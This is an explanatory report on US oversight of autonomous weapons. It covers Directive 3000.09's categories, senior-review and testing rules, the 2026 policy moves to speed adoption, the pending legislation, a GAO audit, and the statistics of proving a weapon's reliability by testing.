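# Testing and Human Authority Requirements for Autonomous Weapons: Do They Slow Adoption or Prevent Errors?

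## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what does oversight of one consist of?

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 for short, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition covers a drone that searches an area for tanks and dives on the first one its software recognises, as well as shipboard guns, in naval use for more than forty years, that fire by algorithm at incoming missiles.

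About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. Many older systems follow fixed rules. Newer ones can carry an image classifier, a program trained on pictures of targets such as Russian tanks. Heavy jamming in Ukraine, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, has given armies a strong reason to want these newer weapons. The United States is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap unmanned systems at scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operational capability.

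Armed forces test and review these weapons before issuing them to units, and they keep people in authority over how the weapons are used. Critics claim that these checks delay weapons that troops need now. When he announced the Pentagon's new command, Autowarcom, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported.

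Defenders of the checks say they prevent errors and build trust. In early 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to the company's models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, his reason was that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

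The Defense Department now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. A September 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### The steps of an attack

Military planners call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Versions differ, but it can be described in six steps: a person or machine finds a possible target, identifies it, tracks it, decides to attack it, strikes it, and assesses the result.

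Machines have long performed several of these steps. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself through the final approach, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The classification therefore depends on the "decide" step, which the directive calls target selection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the categories are based on the operator's role, not on the weapon's technological sophistication.

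| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Strike | Machine, against the target a person chose | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
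| Assess | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. Their operators can halt an engagement, but the weapon does not wait for their consent.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human oversight in terms of a "loop." The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of an autonomous weapon that runs unsupervised. But *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, puts the human on the loop of semi-autonomous systems, so a reader has to check what a writer means by "on the loop."

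In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon that then operates by itself.

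### Four weapons

The Phalanx is a large rapid-fire gun that protects ships. As Horowitz described it to Schneider, an operator switches on an algorithm when more missiles are coming in than the crew can deal with, and the gun then picks out and shoots at the missiles automatically. Since the crew can also intervene, the Phalanx fits the operator-supervised category. But *Warfare* lists it as out of the loop, on the ground that people monitor and react so much less well than the machine. This reasoning has some merit. The Department of Defense defines supervision as being able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and an operator facing a missile that is seconds away has very little time to notice a mistake, so having an off switch doesn't by itself show that the gun is supervised.

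The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmissions and destroys the radar that emits them. A radar-homing missile, which Horowitz gives as a standard example of a semi-autonomous weapon, works similarly: its seeker turns on during flight, detects a radar and guides the missile to it. Neither weapon needs supervision after launch. But the pilot who fires the missile has a particular radar in mind and believes it is a legitimate target, while the Harpy's operator sends it to attack whichever enemy radar it detects. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* therefore calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the American definition.

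Directive 3000.09 classes "fire and forget" munitions like this missile as semi-autonomous if the unit's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The human selection of targets is therefore only as good as those procedures. Horowitz admitted to Schneider that the radar might turn out to be on top of a school or a hospital.

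Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area before it dives at a target and explodes. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can reportedly use onboard AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no radio contact, which would make it an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no one has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy on a single platform and that the V2U comes closest. But the paper sets a higher standard than the Pentagon does, requiring a machine that receives a goal and then plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A drone could fall short of that and still select and engage targets unaided.

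Public evidence about such weapons is also weak. Much of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukraine, where Russia uses it. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone has been disputed since 2021. A UN report described its use in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, are instead used with less autonomy than they are capable of. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. If that is still the practice, armed forces are using the drones as semi-autonomous weapons,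 although they could operate with only human supervision. Switching to supervised operation might require only different orders and perhaps a different software setting. Directive 3000.09 covers this possibility by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous for the purpose of approval.

### Disputed edges

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. Under Directive 3000.09, that group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator did select that group,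 but it no longer exists as a group, and the software would have to work out which vehicles had been in it. If one of those attacks broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

Governments have also argued over the definition in Geneva, where an expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. An earlier version had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that the word "identify" became one of the most debated points of the September 2025 session. Adding a task may narrow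 the category, because a weapon that selects and engages targets might fall outside the definition if a person identifies them.

The two definitions treat target groups similarly. Under the Geneva draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets. A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records an explanation that this includes a weapon that chooses for itself which objects to attack within a class. States have not made any of this binding. In November 2026 they agreed to keep working for another two years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

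Bondar and Mande object instead that people applying the American definition look only at the drone or the missile. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike can also select and engage targets, and they want Directive 3000.09 to cover it. CSIS noted that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 had just ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The proposal would change oversight substantially, because the testing and review duties for a weapon would also apply to the targeting system behind it.

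### Oversight before fielding

Oversight is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense's stated goal is to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective. Directive 3000.09 expressly rules out pursuing the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The oversight measures described below are ways to find out whether a weapon has reached those levels, or to limit the harm if it hasn't.

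Fielding a weapon means putting it into service with military units, rather than trying it in tests, exercises or experiments. Oversight before fielding begins with requirements, which state in writing what the weapon must do. For an imaginary munition that hunts for one model of tank, the requirements might state from how far away and in what weather it must recognise that tank, and how often it may mistake a lorry for one.

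Engineers then verify the weapon, which means checking whether they have built what the requirements describe. Validation means checking whether the finished weapon meets the real need in the setting where troops will use it. The munition could pass verification and fail validation. If the requirements assumed uncovered tanks in open fields, but the enemy parks its tanks under netting in a wood, the software would perform exactly as specified and be of little use.

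Most of the evidence for both comes from test and evaluation, which means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the system against its specification. For the munition, that could mean testing it on thousands of stored images and flying it several times over a range with parked vehicles. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon under realistic combat conditions, including jamming and bad light. Faults in how people and the machine work together tend to show up at this stage. The Department of Defense counts such faults among the causes of weapon failure, along with human error, software errors, jamming and decoys.

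In red-teaming, testers act as the adversary and try to make the system fail, for instance by building plywood tanks, repainting real ones or sending false signals. They look for conditions that the munition's designers missed and that ordinary tests may therefore leave out.

Officials use legal and senior reviews to decide what to do with test results. In a legal review, lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. In a senior review, high officials decide whether to allow the weapon to be developed and, later, fielded. The United States requires senior review for some autonomous weapons and exempts others. Reviewers would have little evidence to judge a weapon by without test data, but the data alone would not oblige anyone to act.

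### Oversight in use

Once a unit has the weapon, the people who use it become responsible for overseeing it. They approve the use of force, supervise the weapon while it operates, are able to stop it, and answer for the result. In American policy, these duties rest largely on rules other than Directive 3000.09. Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance tied to treaty obligations governs how people take part in the decision to use force.

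What each part of oversight can do depends on the category of weapon. With the Altius, as Anduril's chief executive described it, a person approves each target after the drone has found it. A Phalanx crew approves a mode of operation, then supervises the gun and can stop it. With a drone like the V2U, if the reports are right, a person approves an area or a type of target before launch, and nobody may be able to supervise or stop the drone afterwards. That would leave only accountability, which can lead to punishment for an error and perhaps deter the next one, but comes too late for the people the weapon has hit.

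*Warfare* sets out two views on whether anyone can be held accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. One is that a machine has no criminal intent, and it may be unfair to blame a commander for behaviour the commander could not have predicted. The other is that a person still chose to activate the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool. Horowitz takes the second view more firmly, holding that human responsibility for the use of force is the same for an autonomous weapon as for a bow and arrow.

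That reply is strongest when the commander knew how the weapon was likely to behave, and that knowledge has to come largely from testing. A commander can't sensibly approve a launch over a wooded area if nobody has tested the weapon among trees. Testing matters more when people can do less after activation. An operator can't stop a bad engagement without a display that shows what the system is doing, so Directive 3000.09 requires clear feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

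## What must the US military show before it fields an autonomous weapon?

The US armed forces may field a weapon that kills without a person approving each attack. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), they must first test it, have lawyers review it and, for many such weapons, get approval from senior officials twice. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or contain the phrase "in the loop".

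The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it leaves undefined. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including some in the department, believe it does. In June 2026 a defence official told reporters that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

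To see how the rules work, suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a square of countryside ten kilometres wide, searches it for armoured vehicles with a camera and an image classifier, and dives on the first one it recognises. The crew chooses the square and the type of vehicle, but not the individual vehicle, and expects to lose radio contact soon after launch.

### Does the drone need senior approval?

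The directive applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It covers the drone because the drone carries a warhead and guides itself. The drone counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because its software chooses the target.

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless it is exempt. Guns like the Phalanx are exempt when they defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels are exempt on similar terms. So are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would include some jammers. Purely semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior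 approval either.

Adding a video link and an abort button wouldn't exempt the Army's drone from the review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons are for defence and the drone searches for targets to attack. The Army could avoid the review by removing the autonomous mode, so that an operator has to pick every vehicle. It is less clear whether the Army could avoid it by keeping that mode and promising not to use it. The directive's policy section treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, but its flow chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously.

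The service that wants a weapon also submits it for review. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only if the service asks. The main protection against a service wrongly exempting its own weapon is that acquisition rules are supposed to require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

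### The two reviews

Before formal development, the drone needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. A programme of modest size enters formal development after passing a preliminary design review, so the Army can experiment with early versions before it asks for approval. Before fielding the drone, the Army needs approval again from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman, and also from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

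The table sets out what these officials have to verify each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training let them exercise it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions | No separate item |
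| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, and so is a way to monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
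| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are understandable and show the system's status |
| AI ethics policy | Plans exist to comply with it | The weapon's use will comply with it |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The review before development covers designs and plans. For example, the Army would have to explain what the drone does if it has found no armoured vehicle by the end of the period its commander had in mind. Since the drone probably can't request instructions, it would have to give up the attack, perhaps by flying back or crashing somewhere harmless. The Army would also have to explain how it will protect the tractors and buses in the square. It could train a classifier to reject them as targets, and require crews to launch the drone only where there is little civilian traffic.

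The Army needs evidence by the time of the review before fielding, but the directive sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of tractors the drone may mistake for tanks or a minimum number of test flights. Testing has to meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This is sensible because an error by a weapon with a large warhead matters more than an error by a jammer. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without them, two groups of conscientious officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

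### Testing and retesting

The testing rules cover more weapons than the rules on senior approval. They apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, however the department buys it, so a Phalanx-type gun that needs no senior approval still needs testing. Each weapon must go through verification and validation of its hardware and software, then realistic developmental and operational testing.

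To count as "realistic", the tests should give enough confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In the drone's tests, the people playing the enemy should be able to hide vehicles under nets, put out decoys, jam signals, and change their methods once they have seen what the drone does. Testers also have to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed, such as ten drones launched together all diving on the same burning wreck.

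For weapons that use AI, tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. The Army would need this if an enemy welded metal cages over its own tanks and the classifier stopped recognising them. Because reprogramming leaves a weapon partly untested, every change after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The directive eases this burden by calling for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.

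How much retesting the drone needs depends on what has changed. Engineers describe software like the drone's as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking, attacking and aborting, and rules for moving between them. If an update adds a state, such as one in which the drone passes a target to another drone, testers may have to study how the drone behaves in that state. If the update changes the rules for moving between states, the whole system may need another round of operational testing. The Pentagon testing office decides in both cases. The Army also has to watch for changes outside the software, because a drone tested in summer may perform differently over snow.

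Some changes also require new senior approval, before formal development and again before fielding. These include changes that make the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures substantially different from those approved earlier. Retraining the classifier on more pictures of the same tanks would probably not require new approval, but training it to recognise lorries in towns almost certainly would. Many updates will fall between these examples, and the directive doesn't define "substantially".

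### Operational testing and legal review

Federal law also requires testing, mainly for the largest programmes. Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, a major defence programme must complete initial operational testing before it can go beyond low-rate initial production, the stage when a new weapon is made in small batches. The director of the Pentagon testing office then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

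A cheap drone may never cost enough to count as a major programme. In that case, the Army's duty to test it under combat conditions would come from departmental policy, including Directive 3000.09, unless the testing office designates the drone for oversight. The department can change its own policy much more easily than Congress can change a law.

Every weapon under the directive also needs a legal review when the department intends to buy or modify it. One basic question is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody can direct it at a military target. For the drone, the answer depends partly on how reliably the classifier distinguishes armoured vehicles from other traffic, so the lawyers need the test results too. Many other countries conduct such reviews under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined that protocol and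 reviews weapons under its own rules.

The department has already shortened some legal reviews. Under Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to a department release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department later reissued the memorandum. Ten days may be plenty for a jammer much like one the lawyers have already reviewed, but it would be short for a weapon like the drone unless testers had already produced the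 data the lawyers need.

### Who can waive the review?

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiration date for waivers.

The waiver covers only the two rounds of senior approval. The rules on testing and legal review are in other parts of the directive, and the waiver clause doesn't extend to them. If the deputy secretary granted a waiver for the drone, the Army would still have to test it and have lawyers review it, but three senior officials outside the Army would no longer have to confirm that this had happened.

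### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven priority projects. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find new ways to fight using AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration with its intended users. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.

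In the memorandum, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", but AI researchers usually use the word to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. By that definition, a drone that attacks a bus because the bus looks like a troop carrier is imperfectly aligned.

Hegseth justified this by describing military AI as a race. He also wanted the department to learn by giving systems to operators, collecting feedback within days and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. This is a serious argument, because soldiers in the field do find faults that engineers miss, and delay can also lead to deaths. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, he called it unacceptable that the department's committees took months and years, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines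 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

But the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, and it applies one judgment to very different systems. The seven projects also include a programme to give chatbots to three million military and civilian staff. A user can correct and report a chatbot's mistake in a draft memo, but a weapon's mistake may kill a civilian before anyone can correct it. Directive 3000.09 handles this better because its standard of testing depends on how bad an error could be. The measures of success that Hegseth ordered cover speed, usage, effect on the mission and the objectivity of AI models, but not errors or unintended engagements.

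Two of Hegseth's orders could affect testing directly. In one, he told officials to eliminate "blockers" and listed test and evaluation, along with certification, among the areas covered. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing itself as an obstacle. But the wording could also mean removing whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of test ranges.

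In the other, he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning any that don't come from an act of Congress. Directive 3000.09 is such a requirement, though Hegseth didn't mention it in the memorandum and may not have meant the board to touch it. Taken literally, the memorandum could let the board waive the directive's testing rules, which the deputy secretary's waiver doesn't cover. The board couldn't waive the operational testing that federal law requires of major programmes.

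### The order to revise the directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review of the directive to keep up with AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

The president's order gives little guidance on what the new text should contain, and a revision could keep or drop both rounds of senior approval and still comply. The revision should ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the administration's wider policy on AI in national security. That policy aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The policy also calls for AI that is reliable,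 robust, steerable and controllable, and for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum orders standardised testing methods within 120 days and a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision, was less concerned. He said he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that he and his colleagues wrote the current version to adapt to new technology. Commanders do have an incentive to avoid weapons that fail, but it is weaker for errors that harm civilians than for errors that lose battles.

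The deadline was 3 September 2026. The department doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the public rule. It may not cover all current policy, because Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters.

### The Senate's attempt to make the rules law

While the White House was ordering a revision, senators were trying to turn the existing review into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and include substantial parts of a bill by Senator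 Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions.

The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, but the provisions would require the directive's review process and set criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. They would also require several functions that let people supervise and stop a weapon. The Pentagon testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries.

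The draft would also create an incident repository with data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS. These may be the most useful parts of the bill for judging whether testing prevents errors. Near misses matter because serious failures may be too rare to reveal a pattern. If the Army's drone locked on to a school bus and an operator stopped it in time, nobody would be hurt, but engineers elsewhere would want to know.

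Putting the review into law would also keep the department from dropping it on its own. Hegseth or a successor can rewrite a directive, and the Barrier Removal Board has authority only over requirements that are not in statute. Neither could set aside a law unless Congress wrote a waiver into it.

The bill has made little progress since June, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee had approved it 18–9. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50–46 in favour of moving ahead with it, short of the 60 votes needed, and by mid-November it had not taken the bill up again. The House passed its own version 216–212 on 22 July. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise, and Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

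There was still no sign of a final act in early December. If Congress doesn't pass one before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. This might only delay the testing provisions, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The Pentagon's plans for more autonomous weapons depend less on the bill. The officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command wrote in a 30 November memorandum that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Vincent reported.

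### What auditors found in ten AI projects

The public has little information about how closely the department follows its own rules for autonomous weapons. The nearest thing to an audit is *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of military AI in general, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on six tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan, the Pathway, with 64 lines of effort.

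The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explained that GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected uses. These were weapons and tools whose functions included recognising targets automatically, processing surveillance and helping commanders make decisions.

Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, according to KJZZ. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

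Assessments are meant to find risks, so the six reports of risk are not necessarily a bad sign. The other two results are more worrying, although some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided how to monitor its system. Ten projects are also a small sample, GAO did not choose them to represent the other 368, and the officials were describing their own work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum and aren't binding rules.

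Some of these duties are firmer for an autonomous weapon, however. Directive 3000.09 requires the weapon to be consistent with the Pathway, and the officials who approve it for fielding must verify that it is and that a monitoring regime exists. If the Army's drone came up for approval and its managers didn't know whether anyone would monitor it, it should fail.

As of April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The council where officials discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

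GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

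## Why is it hard to prove by testing that an autonomous weapon is reliable?

Suppose the Army flies its tank-hunting drone 300 times over a test range, and the drone attacks only armoured vehicles. That record would probably satisfy most officials if the weapon were an ordinary guided missile. It is weaker evidence for a weapon that chooses its own targets with a learned classifier, because it covers only the range conditions, the software version that flew, and an enemy played by American testers. Simple statistics show how much the record would prove even if all three stayed the same in war.

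### How many trials does it take?

Let p be the failure rate that the Army wants to rule out, where a failure is a flight on which the drone attacks the wrong thing, and let C be the confidence the Army wants. A drone that fails at rate p has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one flight without failure. If the flights are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, its chance of getting through n flights is (1 − p)^n. The Army wants a drone this bad to have at most a small chance, 1 − C, of passing by luck:

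(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest number of trials that will do is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the Army divides ln(0.05) by ln(0.99) and gets 298.07, so it needs 299 flights without a single failure.

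| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below p takes about 3 divided by p trials with no failures, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few additional trials.

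The 95% confidence figure means that a drone that fails on one flight in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. It is not the probability that a drone with such a record is good enough.

A reliable weapon can also fail the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the Army is asking for, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. If it failed once, the Army would need 473 flights in total, with no further failure, to reach the same conclusion.

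Whether 1% is good enough depends partly on how many drones the Army expects to launch. Over 10,000 launches, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 attacks on the wrong target, and a 0.01% rate would mean about one. But the Army would need almost three times as many test flights as combat launches to show that the rate was below 0.01%.

### Why a bomb needs fewer trials

In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on underground nuclear facilities in Iran. All 14 worked as intended, and the Pentagon testing office then removed the bomb from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Taken alone, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19% at 95% confidence. The office presumably had better grounds than those 14 drops, because engineers have a theory of how bombs behave.

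A bomb's path depends on factors such as its weight, shape, speed and release height, and changes gradually as they do. If the bomb hits its aimpoint from the highest and lowest release heights, engineers can calculate what it will do from the heights in between. They check the calculation with a few live drops and can then apply it to many untested conditions. In the same way, they can use a few hundred firings to work out how a guided missile will perform across its whole range of speeds, distances and temperatures.

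Engineers have no comparable theory for a learned classifier. They choose the training method and the pictures, but the classifier learns its patterns from those pictures, and nobody writes the patterns down. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red. The Army's drone might similarly have learned to look for the tracks that tanks leave in mud. It could then find tanks reliably in two wet fields and fail in a dry field between them, and testers would see no sign of the problem in the first two results.

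### Too many situations, and an enemy who chooses among them

Without a theory to predict how a weapon will perform in untested conditions, testers have to cover more of the conditions directly. These include cloud, rain, sun angle, vegetation, snow, passing vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, friendly forces and whatever the enemy does. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations. Just 40 yes-or-no conditions produce about a trillion. The operator of a crewed vehicle notices such conditions and adjusts to them, but testers must find out whether an autonomous weapon's software can do the same.

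A random sample can measure reliability even when the number of possible situations is enormous, just as pollsters can learn about a country of millions by questioning a thousand people chosen at random. If the Army could pick its test conditions at random from the conditions of the coming war, 299 flights without a failure would rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. But the Army doesn't know what those conditions will be. It tests on the ranges it owns, in the weather it gets, against vehicles it can borrow or imitate. If no school bus ever drives across the range, even 30,000 clean flights provide almost no evidence of how the weapon would respond to one.

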